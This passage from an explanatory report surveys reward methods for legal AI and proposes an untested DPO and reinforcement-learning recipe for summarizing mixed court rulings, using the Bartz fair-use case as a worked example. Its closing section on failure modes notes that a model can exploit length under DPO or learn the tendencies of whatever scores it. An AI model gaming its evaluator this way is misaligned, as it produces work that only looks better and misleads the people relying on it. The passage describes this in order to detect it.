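| Statutes, recall | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Statutes, precision | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
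| Prison terms | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Fines | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The largest gains were in finding the right statutes, but they could come from either the reward or Judge-R1's better search system, because Su and colleagues did not test the reward separately. In both models, recall on statutes rose while precision fell a little. A model that learns to mention more conditions could likewise start adding some that the court never set.

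*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the reward better. Its rubric for Chinese legal answers covers writing style, the chain of reasoning, and legal elements. A model judge scores the legal elements from 0 to 1 on the parties, facts, statutes and decision. Because such scores often tie, Cai and colleagues used them to build preference pairs and trained separate reward models that could make finer distinctions.

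They tested the rewards on Qwen3-8B. On a set of tasks that included predicting charges and analyzing cases, the model averaged 57.8 out of 100 at first and 60.6 after training on example answers. Further reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer raised the average only to 60.9, and scores for charges and financial calculations fell. With the learned reward for legal elements, the average reached 66.7. Training the original model with DPO on the rubric's pairs raised its average only to 58.1. Gains were smaller on a separate test of legal reasoning, where the learned reward raised the score from 56.0 to 56.4.

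Rewarding only the final answer did little to improve the steps that support it. If this carries over to summaries, a reward for the correct disposition would not teach a model to keep the conditions, so the conditions would need to be scored separately. Neither Judge-R1 nor *LexReward* targets summaries of mixed rulings. Judge-R1 drafts judgments, and *LexReward*'s rubric gives the decision a single score, which could hide a missing outcome.

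### An untested recipe for mixed rulings

Nobody has trained a model specifically to summarize mixed rulings. The recipe proposed below combines parts of the methods above and is untested.

1. Lawyers write outcome tables for about 100 rulings, half of them mixed and half with one clear result. The Canadian experiments suggest starting at this scale, though conditions may require more.
2. The model in training drafts a full summary of each ruling from the table and the complete text, and a lawyer corrects it.
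3. An editor makes a damaged copy of each summary of a mixed ruling, either merging two outcomes or deleting one condition. For a clear ruling, the damaged copy adds a false hedge or an invented condition.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.
5. If it still loses outcomes or conditions, reinforcement learning follows, with rewards for recalling both.

Training data needs to overrepresent mixed rulings because they are uncommon in practice, but a model trained only on them might learn to describe every result as partial. The two summaries in a pair should be about the same length, or the model could learn to prefer longer summaries instead of more complete ones.

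A pair for *Bartz* could start from this 77-word summary, which gives all four outcomes and four conditions from the earlier scoring example:

> Training language models on the authors' books was fair use, given that the authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing text. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic destroyed each paper copy and did not distribute the scans. Anthropic must face trial over the pirated copies in its library, and buying a book later does not remove liability. The judge did not decide whether other copies made from the library were fair use.

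The damaged copy changes one word in the second sentence, from "destroyed" to "bought":

> Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic bought each paper copy and did not distribute the scans.

The new sentence states nothing false, since Anthropic did buy the books, but it omits the condition that Anthropic destroyed them. The damaged copy would score 0.99 on ROUGE-1 against the original. Both versions would probably pass a check for factual support, and only the outcome table shows which is better.

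DPO suits such a pair because the probability of a summary is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The text before the changed word is identical in both summaries and cancels out, so the training signal starts at that word. Suppose the original model gives "destroyed" a probability of 0.2 there and "bought" 0.3, and training changes these to 0.4 and 0.15. Ignoring small differences in the later words, the bracket in the formula becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The ordinary training loss would be spread over all 77 words.

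A second damaged copy could merge two outcomes by replacing the third sentence with "Keeping pirated copies in its library was part of the training use." Anthropic made this argument and the court rejected it, so the pair would also train the model not to attribute a party's argument to the court. *TrueBrief* (2026), which describes a method for making small models more faithful, uses a version of DPO that compares one good summary with the average of several bad ones, so both damaged copies could be used at once.

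For the reinforcement learning stage, the reward could be:

Reward = ½ × outcome recall + ½ × (condition precision × condition recall) − contradiction rate

Condition precision is the share of a summary's conditions that the ruling supports. Multiplying it by recall follows *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments that uses the same product to reward lists of charges and statutes. A summary that kept both of a ruling's two conditions but invented two more would score 0.5 for conditions (recall of 1 × precision of 0.5), the same as one that kept only one condition and invented none. *JPO* scores an empty list 0, which makes sense for criminal charges. But a clear ruling may have no conditions, so a summary that correctly states none should get full marks.

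The full summary of *Bartz* would earn 1.0, and the copy that omits the destroyed books would earn 0.875. The bare statement that training and scanning were fair use would earn 0.25. If a model wrote the full summary once, the incomplete copy once and the short statement twice, GRPO would give them advantages of about 1.2, 0.8 and −1.0. The incomplete copy would still become more likely because it scores much higher than the short statements. This is a reason to train on close pairs first.

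### How the recipe could fail

The training recipe would be worth using only if the trained model did better on new rulings than the same model with a good outcome-table prompt. Large current models may need only the prompt. Even if training led to a clear improvement, there could still be one of several underlying problems.

A model trained with DPO to keep outcomes and conditions might include more of them only because it writes longer summaries. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DPO can exploit response length. Testers could compare the model before and after training at fixed limits, such as 80 and 150 words, and count the words it actually uses. If the trained model's advantage disappeared at equal length, it would have learned to write more rather than to choose better what to include.

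It might also hedge clear rulings, for instance by writing that a court "largely" affirmed a judgment it affirmed in full. Evaluators can test for this by running the model on a separate set of clear rulings and counting how many it describes as mixed or conditional. Even a low rate would matter. If 9% of rulings are mixed, as in the hand-coded appeals data, a model that wrongly hedged 10% of the clear ones would get about nine summaries in every 100 wrong, as many as a model that described every mixed ruling as clear.

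Invented conditions are harder to spot because they make a summary look careful. A lawyer can check each stated condition against the ruling and calculate condition precision. Testers can also edit the ruling. If they removed every passage about the destroyed paper copies from *Bartz* and the model still mentioned them, it would be drawing on memorized material or learned patterns instead of the text. This check is especially useful for famous cases, which may appear many times in a model's training data.

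All these tests need a different evaluator from the one that supplied the rewards, because a model can learn the tendencies of whatever scores it. In the hospital experiment, the share of contradicted claims fell to 1.9% when measured by the model that had selected the training pairs, but only to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o. The two evaluators used different evidence, so the figures are not directly comparable. Lawyers would have to read a sample of the summaries alongside the rulings, without knowing which ones came from the trained model.
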